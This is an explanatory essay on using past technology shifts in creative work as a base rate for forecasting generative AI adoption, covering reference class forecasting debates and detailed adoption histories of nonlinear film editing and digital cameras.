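# Past technology changes in creative work as a base rate for generative AI adoption

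## What a base rate is and what this one is meant to forecast

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across a set of past cases. The set is called the reference class, and it contains the cases a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to learn from. Here the new case is generative AI, and the forecast is the year in which more than half of the people in a creative occupation, such as film editors, illustrators or session musicians, will use it in their paid work. Film, photography and music have adopted several new production technologies since the 1960s, and forecasters often start from how long those took to spread.

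Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video, usually in response to a written instruction. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing works, adjusting its internal numbers until it can reproduce the patterns in the collection. An illustrator might use it to draft versions of a book cover, an editor to lengthen a shot that ends half a second too early, and a music producer to add a string part without hiring players.

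### Reference class forecasting

The procedure for getting from past cases to a forecast is reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Choose a class of past, similar cases. It has to be large enough to support statistics, and narrow enough that its members really compare with the new case.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible records.
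3. Place the new case in the distribution, which gives its most likely outcome.

The forecaster does not try to predict the specific events that will help or hinder the new project. Flyvbjerg developed the method for transport projects, where the need was clear because rail lines cost on average 44.7% more than planners had forecast. A planner with a €1 billion estimate for a new line would start from about €1.45 billion before considering the project's details. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport and the Treasury decided to use the method to appraise large transport schemes.

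The standard illustration of a base rate comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked each member to write down, privately, how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

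Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Fox could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and ranked the present team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

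Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking in that room the inside view and the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, which here were the chapters already written, the plan for the rest, and a few months added for safety. It left out the divorces, illnesses and problems with officials that later delayed the work, because nobody could have listed them beforehand. The outside view sets aside the details of the case and treats it as one member of a class. Kahneman recommends using the base rate as an anchor and then adjusting for what is known about the case. For example, one could guess a New York woman's height from the city average, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

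Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and a single anecdote is weak evidence. The outside view is only meant to show roughly where the answer lies, based on a well-chosen reference class, and experiments on everyday planning support this. In one experiment, Japanese students expected on average to finish an essay ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had usually finished earlier essays.

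Fox's answer also usefully included the failures. Someone who surveyed only published textbooks would have found the seven to ten years but missed the 40% of teams that gave up. A forecaster who studies only the music and film technologies that caught on risks missing the failures in the same way.

### The dispute over which class to choose

With textbooks the reference class was fairly obvious, but often it is not. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a five-step version of the method that treats choosing the class as partly an art and ends with two steps to correct the forecaster's intuition about where the project falls. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave the example of predicting a film's success, where one could look at the director's earlier films or at other films in the genre. He said that no single class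 is right and that it is safer to consult more than one.

Even with plenty of data, forecasters can disagree about which reference class to use. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) illustrates this by asking how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Men in North Korea have a life expectancy of 68, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might be a better class than either his countrymen or his family. So might dictators of small nuclear powers who have seen what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up a weapons programme, but that class contains only Kim. Manheim concludes that every reference class rests on a model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist will pick different ones, each for good reasons.

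*Inside/Outside View* (2021), on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, summarises a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson holds that anyone making predictions about the far future should take the "outside view", which means looking for a class of similar cases instead of trying to picture what will happen. Yudkowsky replies that the experiments supporting this method concerned cases that closely resembled one another. This year's Christmas shopping is very like last year's, but the invention of the internet is not very like the invention of agriculture. If one person compares the internet with agriculture and another compares it with television, both can claim the outside view and neither can win the argument. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he complains that people use the phrase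 "outside view" to shut down debate.

People were already arguing about how to choose a reference class in October 2005, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant suggested forecasting events that seem to have no precedent by collecting every past prediction of a supposedly unique event and counting how many came true. The other objected that if a class isn't immediately obvious, you can't invent it and still call the result an outside view.

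Forecasters could disagree about which past changes generative AI resembles. One might class it with synthesizers and digital cameras, as a tool that professionals adopt. Another might say that a program which delivers a finished illustration is more like a cheaper supplier, and that the right precedents are the times studios sent work abroad. The first class leads to a forecast of how widely illustrators will use generative AI, and the second to a forecast of how many commissions they will lose to it.

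### Kokotajlo's critique and the replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, carried the criticism further in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), which lists the things that people discussing AI had come to call the outside view. They include counting similar past events, extending a trend line, deferring to experts, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all, and argued that even some of what people call reference class forecasting is analogy, which uses fewer cases and looser similarities. The research supporting the outside view tested strict reference class forecasting, but the looser methods gain credibility from sharing the name. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and saying which method one is using.

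Several readers disagreed. One reviewer on LessWrong objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving those words up. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask speakers exactly what they mean. Another defended the distinction, arguing that reasoning from patterns in past cases differs in kind from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that the milder advice was sensible but stood by the stronger version.

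The stronger reply comes from forecasting tournaments. Between 2010 and 2020 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had thousands of volunteers and paid participants give probabilities for hundreds of political and economic questions, and scored their forecasts against what happened. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong-un craves attention when ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. For *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to recognise explanations like the second forecaster's, which compare an event with similar ones, and then checked whether the people who wrote them forecast more accurately.

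Forecasters who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate. In the tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between using comparison classes and accuracy, the highest for any feature of the explanations they measured. In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, the correlation was 0.18. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. It also doesn't show that the comparisons caused the accuracy, since careful people may both look up precedents and forecast well for other reasons. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the first tournament, had trained some of its forecasters and asked them to record which lessons they used for each forecast. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, an earlier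 result from that team also showed that using comparison classes correlated with accuracy, while using some other lessons correlated with inaccuracy.

This answers part of the objection about tennis. The tournament forecasters also had many possible classes to choose from for every question, and those who used them still scored better. But their questions closed within weeks or months, seldom much more than a year, so the tournaments offer no direct evidence on forecasting how a profession will work in fifteen years. Karvetski and colleagues also acknowledge that insight into an unusual case will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude class whose members do not belong together.

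Flyvbjerg warns that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. Both warnings apply fully here. By Kokotajlo's standard, a handful of technologies spread over several decades is close to the line between a reference class and an analogy. It makes sense to keep the method but widen the range it produces, and to treat the middle of that range as a starting point for adjustment.

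### Adoption, absorption and the five technologies

Forecasting how fast a tool will spread requires an idea of the shape adoption takes over time. New tools usually spread along an S-shaped curve. At first only a few enthusiasts use the tool, because it is expensive or clumsy and nobody else's work depends on it. Then prices fall, colleagues see results, employers begin to expect it, and the share of people using it rises steeply. Growth slows towards the end because the remaining people have reasons not to adopt it. A logistic formula describes the curve by its ceiling, midpoint and steepness.

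Forecasters often summarise the steep part of an adoption curve by its 10–90 time, the number of years use takes to rise from 10% to 90%. If a tool reaches 10% of a profession six years after it goes on sale and 90% ten years after that, its 10–90 time is ten years. An observer in year four would see hardly any change, and extending a straight line through those first years would put the halfway mark decades too late. Use of a failed technology also stays low for years, so early figures alone are weak evidence of whether a tool will spread.

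Adoption here means that a stated share of a stated group uses the tool. Absorption comes later, when jobs, training and contracts have changed to fit it. An editor who uses generative AI to remove a stray microphone from one shot has adopted it, at least on a generous definition. The trade will have absorbed it when producers budget for fewer or different assistants, film schools routinely teach it, and union agreements contain terms for it. Absorption can come years after adoption. People who describe AI as "transforming" an industry often give the date of adoption for changes that come only with absorption.

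The class of past cases has five members:

- Synthesizers are electronic instruments that generate sound instead of picking it up from a string, a reed or a drum.
- Nonlinear editing is the cutting of film and video on a computer, where an editor can rearrange shots in any order without physically cutting film or re-recording tape.
- Computer-generated imagery consists of pictures that artists build or alter with software, for effects shots or for whole animated films.
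- Digital cameras record images with an electronic sensor in place of film.
- Auto-Tune is software, on sale since 1997, that corrects the pitch of a recorded voice.

### What forecasters already ask about AI and film

People forecast dates for this sort of question on Metaculus, a public website that combines participants' probabilities for future events. Forecasters in Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) estimate when such a film will reach first place on a popular streaming service. On 30 October 2025, the median forecast from 173 people was 28 June 2029. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from January 2027 to July 2038, and 5.4% of the probability lay after 2199.

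For Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023), the median forecast on 4 March 2025 was 4 July 2030, from 100 forecasters, with the middle half between July 2027 and December 2035. The combined forecast still gave 4.4% to dates before 2024, which had already passed, so some entries were probably old ones that nobody had revised. The forecasts for the two questions were read eight months apart, which may partly explain the one-year gap between their medians.

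RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix* (2023) covered a shorter period, the eleven weeks from mid-June to the start of September 2023. Forecasters' final estimate was a 1% chance that one of six large streaming services would release an AI-generated film or episode of at least 20 minutes in that time.

All these figures predate the 2026 Tribeca Film Festival, which showed *Dreams of Violets*. Prof G Media describes the film as the first AI-generated live-action feature in the official lineup of a major film festival. A festival screening does not by itself satisfy either Metaculus question, but forecasters who expected it would have had reason to change their forecast dates.

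More importantly, each of these questions concerns a single film, made entirely by AI, that succeeds with audiences or critics. One small team could make such a film while most editors go on working as before, and nearly every editor could be using generative AI for part of the job each week without any such film appearing. A median of 2029 or 2030 for a hit film therefore does not estimate when half the profession will have adopted the tool. The spread of synthesizers or digital cameras among working professionals is much more relevant to the question about editors than to the one about the hit film.

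## Choosing a start date, a population and a threshold: the case of film editing

Feature-film editors moved from cutting film by hand to editing on computers within a few years in the 1990s. In *Converging Technologies and Newton's Third Law of Motion*, Case (1995) told film and television engineers that their industry had adopted computer editing faster than any comparable innovation. But a machine of this general kind existed in the late 1960s, and measured from then, the change took more than 25 years.

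The two figures differ because they start from different events. To measure how long a technology took to spread, a forecaster has to choose a start event from which to count the years, a population of works or workers, and a threshold, which is the share of that population that counts as adoption. Film editing has enough dated evidence to show how much each choice changes the result.

### Cutting film, editing tape and nonlinear editing

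For most of the twentieth century, film editors worked on a positive copy of the footage, known as the work print. They cut it into shots, joined them by hand, and watched the result on a Moviola, a viewing machine from the 1920s, or later on a flatbed table such as the Steenbeck. A negative cutter then cut the original negative to match the approved version, according to Follows's *When and how the film business went digital*. The work was slow, and even a simple effect such as a dissolve meant sending film to an outside shop and waiting days. But editors could insert a shot at any join without changing the rest of the film.

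Editors lost that freedom with videotape. They built up a programme by copying shots in order from one tape to another, a method called linear editing, so lengthening an early shot usually meant re-recording everything after it. Broadcast Beat's *Non-Linear Editing and the Arrival of Avid* also calls hand-cut film editing linear, but film editors never had to work in order.

In nonlinear editing, the original recordings stay untouched. The computer keeps a list, known as an edit decision list, of which stretch of which recording to play next, and the editor changes the film by changing the list. The editor can keep ten versions of a scene and compare them. For a film that cinemas would show on celluloid, the negative cutter worked from the final list. Early nonlinear systems stored pictures on tapes or laserdiscs, while the systems that eventually spread stored them digitally on hard disks.

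### From a 1968 demonstration to a Hollywood majority

Walter Murch, who later edited *Apocalypse Now* and *The English Patient*, first saw a computer-controlled editing machine in 1968. In fxguide's *Walter Murch on the path to digital*, Murch recalls that the directors Francis Ford Coppola and George Lucas took him to see it at Memorex, which had built it with a company called CMX. Its stacks of large disks, on five units the size of washing machines, held a total of five minutes of black-and-white film. The makers intended it for commercials, where clients paid a lot and kept asking to see another version. Murch went back to his Moviola thinking electronic editing would be everywhere in five years.

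A year or two later, while preparing *The Godfather*, Coppola asked Murch to work out how to edit it on the CMX machine. Paramount rejected the proposal.

CMX, a joint venture of the broadcaster CBS and Memorex, launched the CMX 600 in 1971, so Murch may have seen a prototype or may misremember the date as slightly earlier. The system held about half an hour of poor-quality black-and-white video, and its disk drives took up a few hundred square feet, according to WCI's *The First Non Linear Edit System*.

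The next two serious attempts appeared at the 1984 convention of the National Association of Broadcasters, the main American trade show for television equipment. The Montage Picture Processor held 17 identical copies of the footage on modified Betamax video recorders, so that one machine could always be ready to play the next shot. EditDroid, from Lucas's company Lucasfilm, kept the footage on laserdiscs. Its computer controlled several players and displayed a timeline and bins of shots, much as editing software does now.

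EditDroid did badly. Eddie AI's *The Lost City of NLEs*, a newsletter from a company that sells editing software, puts the total at only 30 machines, after a $40 million investment in EditDroid and a companion sound system. A disc held about 30 minutes a side, discs scratched, players lost synchronisation, and preparing new discs took a week or two. Lucas had not used EditDroid to cut *Return of the Jedi*, which did not help sales. Oliver Stone used it on *The Doors*, and Lucasfilm used it on the television series *The Young Indiana Jones Chronicles*. In 1993 Lucasfilm sold the system to Avid Technology, a young company in Massachusetts.

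Avid showed a prototype of its Media Composer in a hotel suite in 1987 and began selling it in 1989. Its first customers were mostly editors of commercials in New York, because the company wanted to fix the faults before approaching Hollywood. The company history *Avid Technology Inc* gives a price of $50,000 to $80,000. Avid's main rival, Lightworks, also went on sale in 1989, according to ProVideo Coalition, with a controller copied from the Steenbeck so that film editors would find it familiar.

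In August 1992 Steve Cohen began editing *Lost in Yonkers* on Avid's first Film Composer, which ran at film's 24 frames per second. *Crossing the Line*, an engineering paper published in February 1997, supports the date by putting the arrival of 24-frame digital editing just over four years earlier. Ansen and Sawhill reported in *The New Jump Cut* (*Newsweek*, 1996) that editors cut four features on digital systems in 1992. One was *Needful Things*, which Rob Kobrin edited on an Avid.

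According to Murch, 1995 was the first year in which editors cut more films digitally than conventionally. Ansen and Sawhill reported that by 1996 roughly 80% of Hollywood films were edited on Avid or Lightworks. In March 1996 the director Richard Donner was already calling digital editing the industry standard, according to *Film technology joins cutting edge* (Loewnstein, 1996), an article in the UCLA student newspaper.

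People disagree about which film came first, partly because they mean different things by "first". Follows names *Lost in Yonkers* as the first studio film edited digitally and dates it to 1993, while Broadcast Beat dates the start of its editing to 1992. A list of films cut on any nonlinear system would begin earlier and include *The Godfather Part III*, which Murch and colleagues edited on the Montage. These disputes matter little for dating adoption, because one film more or less hardly changes the share of films edited the new way.

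The quality of the evidence for the shares matters more. Follows looked for data on when digital editing became the norm and found none. The 80% figure comes from journalists writing at the time, who presumably got it from people in the business, and the claim of a majority in 1995 comes from one editor's memory many years later. The contemporary reporting deserves more weight, and the editor's recollection should be checked against the 1992 count of four films.

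### Where to start the clock

The date of the majority stays at 1995 in the table below. Only the start event changes.

| Start event | Year | Years until most films were cut digitally |
|---|---|---|
| Murch sees the CMX and Memorex machine | 1968 | 27 |
| EditDroid and Montage appear at the broadcasters' convention | 1984 | 11 |
| Avid and Lightworks go on sale | 1989 | 6 |
| Editors cut four features digitally | 1992 | 3 |

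A forecaster could accurately quote 27 years to argue that professions change slowly, or three years to argue that they change quickly. Anyone comparing film editing with synthesizers or digital cameras therefore has to start every case from the same type of event. If we start counting at a laboratory demonstration for one technology and at the first hit made with another, the difference between the two durations is a poor measure of how fast the professions moved.

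The starting event also has to be of a type that has already happened with generative AI, which companies already sell as a product. The 27-year count includes two decades in which nobody could buy a system that would hold a feature film, so it is a poor guide to what follows once a usable product is on the market, and the six-year count is the closer comparison.

But someone in 1984 could have reasoned the same way. EditDroid had a famous backer and a good demonstration, and a forecaster who counted six years from that convention would have expected a majority by 1990. We know only in hindsight that the right product arrived in 1989. Starting in 1992 is riskier still, because the four features mark the point where adoption began to climb, and a technology that never catches on has no such point. The method would introduce selection bias by dropping the failures and keeping the fast successes.

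How one classifies EditDroid matters for the same reason. Lucasfilm's *Edgar Burcksen Passes Away*, a tribute to one of the editors of *Young Indiana Jones*, describes Avid building EditDroid into Media Composer. A colourist whom Eddie AI quotes was less sure that Avid had reused all of EditDroid's designs. If EditDroid was an early version of nonlinear editing, it belongs to the slow start of a technology that succeeded, but if it was a separate technology, the base rate has to count it as a failure. Forecasters should make this choice by a rule they set before looking at how each product fared.

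The first product on sale is the most practical start event for comparing cases, since sales dates are usually on record, even for products that failed. But what counts as a first product needs defining. The CMX 600 was on sale in 1971, and counting from then gives 24 years. Requiring that the product could do the whole professional job moves the start date to 1989 at the earliest, and arguably to 1992, when Avid had a system that ran at film speed.

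### Whose films to count

In the summer of 1988, the editors' honorary society reported in its magazine that practically all post-production for cinema release was still done on film (American Cinema Editors, 1988). Television and other markets mixed film with tape, and network television was usually shot on film and finished on video. A forecaster measuring the use of electronic methods that year would have found the change well under way among Hollywood editors as a whole, but almost absent among those working on cinema features.

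Four years later, in 1992, the gap was still wide. Editors cut only four features digitally that year, but *Avid Technology Inc* reports that nearly 1,000 professional television and film post-production sites had Media Composer by then. Commercials and television programmes are short, so they needed less storage, and many never had to return to film. Other professions might show the same pattern, with makers of advertisements or online video adopting a tool years before makers of feature films, so a figure for "video editors" can't be used for film editors.

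The choice of country also matters. Case reported that Atlab, an Australian film laboratory, was processing 80 to 90% of its 16mm negative without making a work print, and nearly as much of its 35mm. Producers there had adopted digital editing largely to save money. Most Hollywood productions, as Case understood it, still made a work print and used it alongside the computer. Australia would therefore rank ahead of Hollywood if adoption meant that editors had abandoned film altogether, but not if it meant only that they made their cutting decisions on a computer.

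The share of films edited digitally also differs from the share of editors who have adopted digital editing. Lisa Churgin cut *Dead Man Walking* by hand because its director, Tim Robbins, wanted weekly screenings and felt that electronic editing offered too many options. Loewnstein reported in March 1996 that Churgin had not yet learned to use an Avid, though she was keen to, so she counted as a non-adopter by either measure. An editor who cut two films by hand and a third on an Avid would count as an adopter, but only one of the three films would count as digital.

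For this reason, the share of editors who had ever used a digital system probably passed half somewhat before the share of films cut mainly on computers did. The forecast for generative AI concerns the share of people in an occupation who use it in their paid work, even occasionally. The share of films is a stricter measure, so comparing the two directly would make generative AI adoption look faster than it is.

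### The adoption curve

With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic formula for an S-shaped curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the share of films that editors cut digitally in year t, t₀ is the midpoint, when the share is 50%, and k is the steepness. The formula is easier to use after rearranging it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds, meaning the number of digitally cut films for every film cut by hand. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so between those two points they grow 81-fold. Their logarithm rises by k each year, which gives:

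10–90 time = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

Digital editing's share was around half in 1995 and roughly 80% in 1996, so the odds rose from about 1 to about 4. The steepness k is therefore ln(4), or about 1.39 a year, and the 10–90 time is 4.39 / 1.39, or about 3.2 years. On this curve, digital editing passed 10% in the middle of 1993 and 90% in the second half of 1996.

A curve of this kind fits any two points exactly, so the fit proves nothing by itself, but the 1992 figure of four films does test the curve. Going back three years from 1995 divides the odds by 4 three times, leaving odds of 1 to 64, or a share of about 1.5%. Four films are 1.5% of 260. Ansen and Sawhill do not give Hollywood's total output for 1992, but the match does not depend much on it, since four films would be 2.7% of 150 or 0.9% of 450. If digital systems had already taken 60% of films in 1995, the curve would put 1992 at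 about 7%, or 19 films out of 260, far more than four.

The curve can also be drawn without Murch's recollection, through the four films of 1992 and the 80% share of 1996, both from the same article. The 10–90 time is then 3.5 years assuming 150 films a year, and 2.9 years assuming 450. In both cases the share passes 50% within two months of the 1995 mark. Annual figures are too coarse to support that precision, but the match does suggest that Murch remembered the year correctly.

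The weakest number is the 80% share for 1996. The 10–90 time would be 4.0 years if the true share was 75%, and 2.5 years if it was 85%. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about three years, probably between two and a half and four.

The measured adoption time depends on the threshold. Counting from 1989, digital editing took a little over four years to reach 10% of Hollywood features, six to reach 50%, and between seven and eight to reach 90%. The last few filmmakers can take much longer to switch, and when they do often depends on individual taste. The credits of *Dead Man Walking* even announced that its makers had used old-fashioned equipment. According to an Avid announcement in Widescreen Review from about 2000, editors had used Avid's Film Composer on every film nominated that year for best picture, directing or editing, a first for any one company's system. This suggests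 near-saturation, but the claim comes from the seller and covers only a handful of prestigious films.

Adoption of 50% is a sensible threshold for comparing technologies. An S-curve is steepest there, so a given error in the estimated share moves the date least. Sources also often record the year a new technology overtook the old one, even when they have no exact percentages. A 10% threshold comes earlier but is hard to date, because few people were counting then.

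### Why Murch's forecast was wrong

In 1968 Murch expected the change to take five years, but by his own account it took twenty before he and his colleagues were editing that way. Majority adoption came seven years after that. Murch was an enthusiast with technical knowledge, and he was right about what editors would eventually want, but he misjudged when everything else the machine needed would be ready.

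Storage was the largest obstacle. Ansen and Sawhill give 800,000 feet as a typical amount of footage to cut down to a 12,000-foot film. At 16 frames to the foot and 24 frames a second, that is about 148 hours. The 1968 machine held five minutes, and the first Avid, two decades later, held only two to six hours.

Early users worked around the limit by choosing suitable projects. Solman's *Non-Fiction Goes Non-Linear*, written when the Avid was new, describes three editor-directors working through nearly 60 hours of material for a series on Muhammad Ali. The programmes were an hour long and roughly chronological, so the team could load one part at a time. One of the three, Deborah Shaffer, found the cutting much faster, but she regarded the sound as only a rough guide and expected to rebuild it from the original recordings. Wide shots looked poor in the small window on the screen.

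The machines of the 1980s had got around the storage problem by keeping the pictures on separate devices, while the computer only directed the traffic between them, as Murch puts it. On *The Godfather Part III*, the editors loaded the Montage with tapes for only one section of the film, and it was complicated to fetch a shot from the end and try it near the beginning. Avid put the pictures and the editing instructions on the same disk.

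That alone was not enough for feature films. In a 2016 interview for Web of Stories, Murch describes two remaining obstacles with digital systems. Disks were so expensive that an editor might load a third of the film, then swap every drive to work on the next third. And only one person could use the system at a time, so an assistant worked on it all night and handed it over in the morning. By 1995, cheaper storage and better software had removed both obstacles.

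Economists use the word complement for another technology or practice that must be in place before a new tool is worth using. Nonlinear editing needed two, disk storage and a way to transfer the finished edit back to film. Solman noted that the first Avid was not designed to guide the cutting of a film negative, which made it nearly useless for a cinema release. The 24-frame Film Composer produced accurate cut lists, which Case credits to Keykode, a system of machine-readable numbers along the film's edge, and to software that matched those numbers to video time codes. Even so, Case knew of several productions on which confusion over the lists had led to a miscut negative, an error that cannot be reversed.

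Price also mattered, though probably less. In 1988 the producers of the British series *Piece of Cake* looked at two electronic systems, Montage and Ediflex, and found them inaccessible and expensive. Instead, they paid to have ordinary editing tables and two Moviolas adapted for an unusual film format. But by 1993, according to *Avid Technology Inc*, an Avid cost less than $100,000, while a fully equipped film-editing studio cost about $1 million.

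Adoption began while some obstacles remained. Case described how Hollywood crews made a quick first assembly from the work print and put only the selected footage on the computer, which saved expensive disk space. Such arrangements help explain how the share climbed in 1993 and 1994, while storage was still a problem. A forecaster can usefully ask which complements a new tool lacks and whether professionals can work around them for the time being. In 1968, storage fell short by a factor of well over a thousand, and no arrangement of the work could make up for that.

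### What changed in the cutting room

By 1996 most Hollywood features were edited on digital systems, but editors, studios and film schools were still reorganizing their work around those systems. This later stage, absorption, can be uneven, as it was in film editing.

Studios had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the machines and expected them to save time. Ansen and Sawhill reported that executives thought they could halve post-production. Richard Marks edited *Assassins* in seven weeks. Studios put several editors on one film to meet a release date, and *The Rock* had four editors on five Avids. Marks, who taught editing at UCLA and helped bring the system there, told Loewnstein he liked the tool a great deal, but he complained that producers had not allowed for the time an editor needs to think.

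Editors' hours did not shrink as planned. Directors who knew the computer could handle more footage began to shoot more, so editors might face a million feet instead of 800,000. Thelma Schoonmaker, who edits Martin Scorsese's films, said that computers saved some time, though less than producers had expected, and that editors' hours, always terrible, had got worse. Editors had also told Case that the new method was not necessarily quicker or cheaper but could produce a better cut. These are the views of prominent editors in the middle of the change, and no survey of working hours supports them, but they agree with one another and come from people who mostly praised the machines.

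The change also affected people outside the cutting room. When producers saved money by not printing the footage, cinematographers lost their usual way of checking focus, exposure and contrast, because compressed video could not show these. Case said every cinematographer he had met was worried about it. Many directors and heads of department also stopped watching the previous day's footage together in a theatre. When fxguide asked Murch whether he missed anything about the old ways of working, he named those screenings.

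Assistants' jobs changed the most. An assistant on a hand-cut film sat beside the editor, found and filed the pieces of film, and learned by watching. On *Ransom*, which Ron Howard was editing digitally in 1996, the two editors each had a room, while the assistants worked in the basement, transferring footage to the computer and cataloguing it. In Australia, Case saw assistants come in at night to load the machine, since only one person could use it at once, and then lose their jobs at the end of the shoot, just as the editing became interesting. They could no longer try a cut in the lunch break or learn how an editor argues with a director and calms a producer.

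Some people had expected this. In 1987 Larry Chernoff, whose company Encore Video did electronic post-production, warned in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, *Hollywood Could End Up Hurt by New Technology*, that the new methods would eventually reduce the number of experienced film editors and assistants. By 1996 Hank Schloss of the Motion Picture Editors Guild, the editors' union, was worried about how anyone would train. Case pointed out that in film laboratories, computers had already taken over the work of the assistants who helped correct a film's colour. The laboratories still needed colour graders, but Case knew of none with less than 15 years in the job, because the assistant posts in which graders had once learned the work no longer existed.

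Case did not expect editing to go entirely the same way, because the software also made it easier for people to teach themselves. Networks let an editor and an assistant work at the same time, which ended the need for a night shift but, as *Ransom* shows, did not bring assistants back into the room. Formal training adjusted fairly quickly. Avid had authorised training centres by 1994, and UCLA's film school dedicated three Avid suites in March 1996, within about a year of the crossover.

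Assistants' chance to practise on real films took longer to return, and it returned because workstations became cheaper. In a separate Web of Stories recording, Murch recalls that Avids were so expensive that a production usually had only two, and sometimes three or four. Apple's editing software Final Cut Pro ran on ordinary computers, so another workstation cost a couple of thousand dollars on an $80 million film. Murch could then give his assistants copies of the footage and let them cut their own scenes.

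## Digital cameras and digital projection

Filmmakers took about ten years to move from film to digital cameras, roughly three times as long as editors took to move to computers. Cinemas replaced their film projectors in five or six years. The two changes overlapped, and the move to digital cameras depended partly on the move to digital projectors. While cinemas could show only film prints, producers who shot digitally still had to pay to copy the finished picture onto film, so digital cameras saved them less money than they did later.

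### The share of films shot digitally

*Technology Adoption and Career Concerns* (Goehring, Mezzanotti and Ravid, 2024) names *Julia and Julia* (1987) as the first full-length film shot with a digital camera, a Sony high-definition video system. The filmmakers had to convert the movie to film for cinemas.

Hollywood showed little interest for another fifteen years. In *Film vs digital*, the data journalist Follows looked up the cameras used on the 100 highest-grossing films in the US for each year from 1996 to 2015. The first to use a digital camera came out in 2002, and 2012 was the first year in which at least half used one. Follows later extended the count to the top 200 films and to 2018 in *The use of digital vs celluloid film on Hollywood movies*. The Pudding's visual essay *Film or Digital?* covers the top 100 from 2006 to 2017. Goehring and colleagues used the broadest sample, including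 films that earned as little as $10,000 in American cinemas. The *List of films shot on digital video prior to 2012* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives rounded figures for some of the years in between.

| Release year | Share using digital cameras | Films covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First digital films appear | Top 100 | Follows |
| 2008 | About 21% | All earning $10,000 or more | Goehring and colleagues |
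| 2012 | At least 50% | Top 100 | Follows |
| 2013 | More than used film | Top 200 | Follows |
| 2014 | Over 80% | Top 200 | Kris Yotam's wiki |
| 2016 | Over 90% | Top 200 | Kris Yotam's wiki |
| 2017 | 92% | Top 100 | The Pudding |
| 2018 | 91% | Top 200 | Follows |
| 2018 | Over 94% | All earning $10,000 or more | Goehring and colleagues |

The apparent dip from 92% to 91% comes from comparing two different lists, and there is no sign of a general return to film between those years.

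Follows can date the change to 2012 in one article and 2013 in another because many films use both formats. Follows counts a picture shot on film under both headings if even one sequence is digital. In 2018, 91% of the top 200 films used digital cameras and 14% used film, so at least 5% used both. Similarly, half of the top 100 could have used digital cameras in 2012 while film was still level or slightly ahead. The crossover year, when more films used digital cameras than film, is therefore 2013.

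The loosest count of adoption includes any use. The RED One, a digital camera that went on sale in August 2007, was used for at least some shots in 10% of the top 100 films of 2009. This count is the closest match for the generative AI forecast, which also includes occasional use.

Release dates also lag the choice of camera. According to Follows, an average Hollywood production shoots for 106 days and reaches American cinemas just under a year later, so its makers chose the camera at least eighteen months before release. The 2013 crossover therefore reflects choices made in 2011 or early 2012. This delay shifts the whole adoption curve later but does not change the 10–90 time. It does distort comparisons with surveys that ask people what they used last week.

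All of these counts rely heavily on IMDb, a film database that depends partly on contributions from its users. Follows found camera details for 84% of the films in the earlier article and 91% of the top 200 in the later one. Goehring and colleagues report a trend nearly identical to Follows's, but both could contain the same errors because they rely on IMDb.

### Genre, budget and festival films

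As with editing, the date of the change depends on which films one counts. Among top-100 films released from 2010 to 2015, 77% of science fiction films used digital cameras, compared with 41% of romances and 33% of war films. A director of photography told Follows that film has a softer look, which people associate with the past, and that it makes actors look more attractive. The cinematographer Rodrigo Prieto wanted a clean image for *Passengers*, which is set on a luxury spaceship, and thought film grain was wrong for it.

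Someone who looked only at science fiction would have dated the switch to digital cameras several years too early for war films. The gap had little to do with cost or skill, as some directors still preferred the results they got with film.

The gap narrowed once Follows added three more years and the second hundred films in each year. In this larger sample, 91% of science fiction films used digital cameras, compared with 73% of romance and war films. The extra years probably do not explain all of the rise for romances. Even if every romance from 2016 to 2018 had used digital cameras, the nine-year share would be only about 61%, assuming the number of romances stayed steady. Lower-earning films, which the earlier study left out, presumably explain much of the rest.

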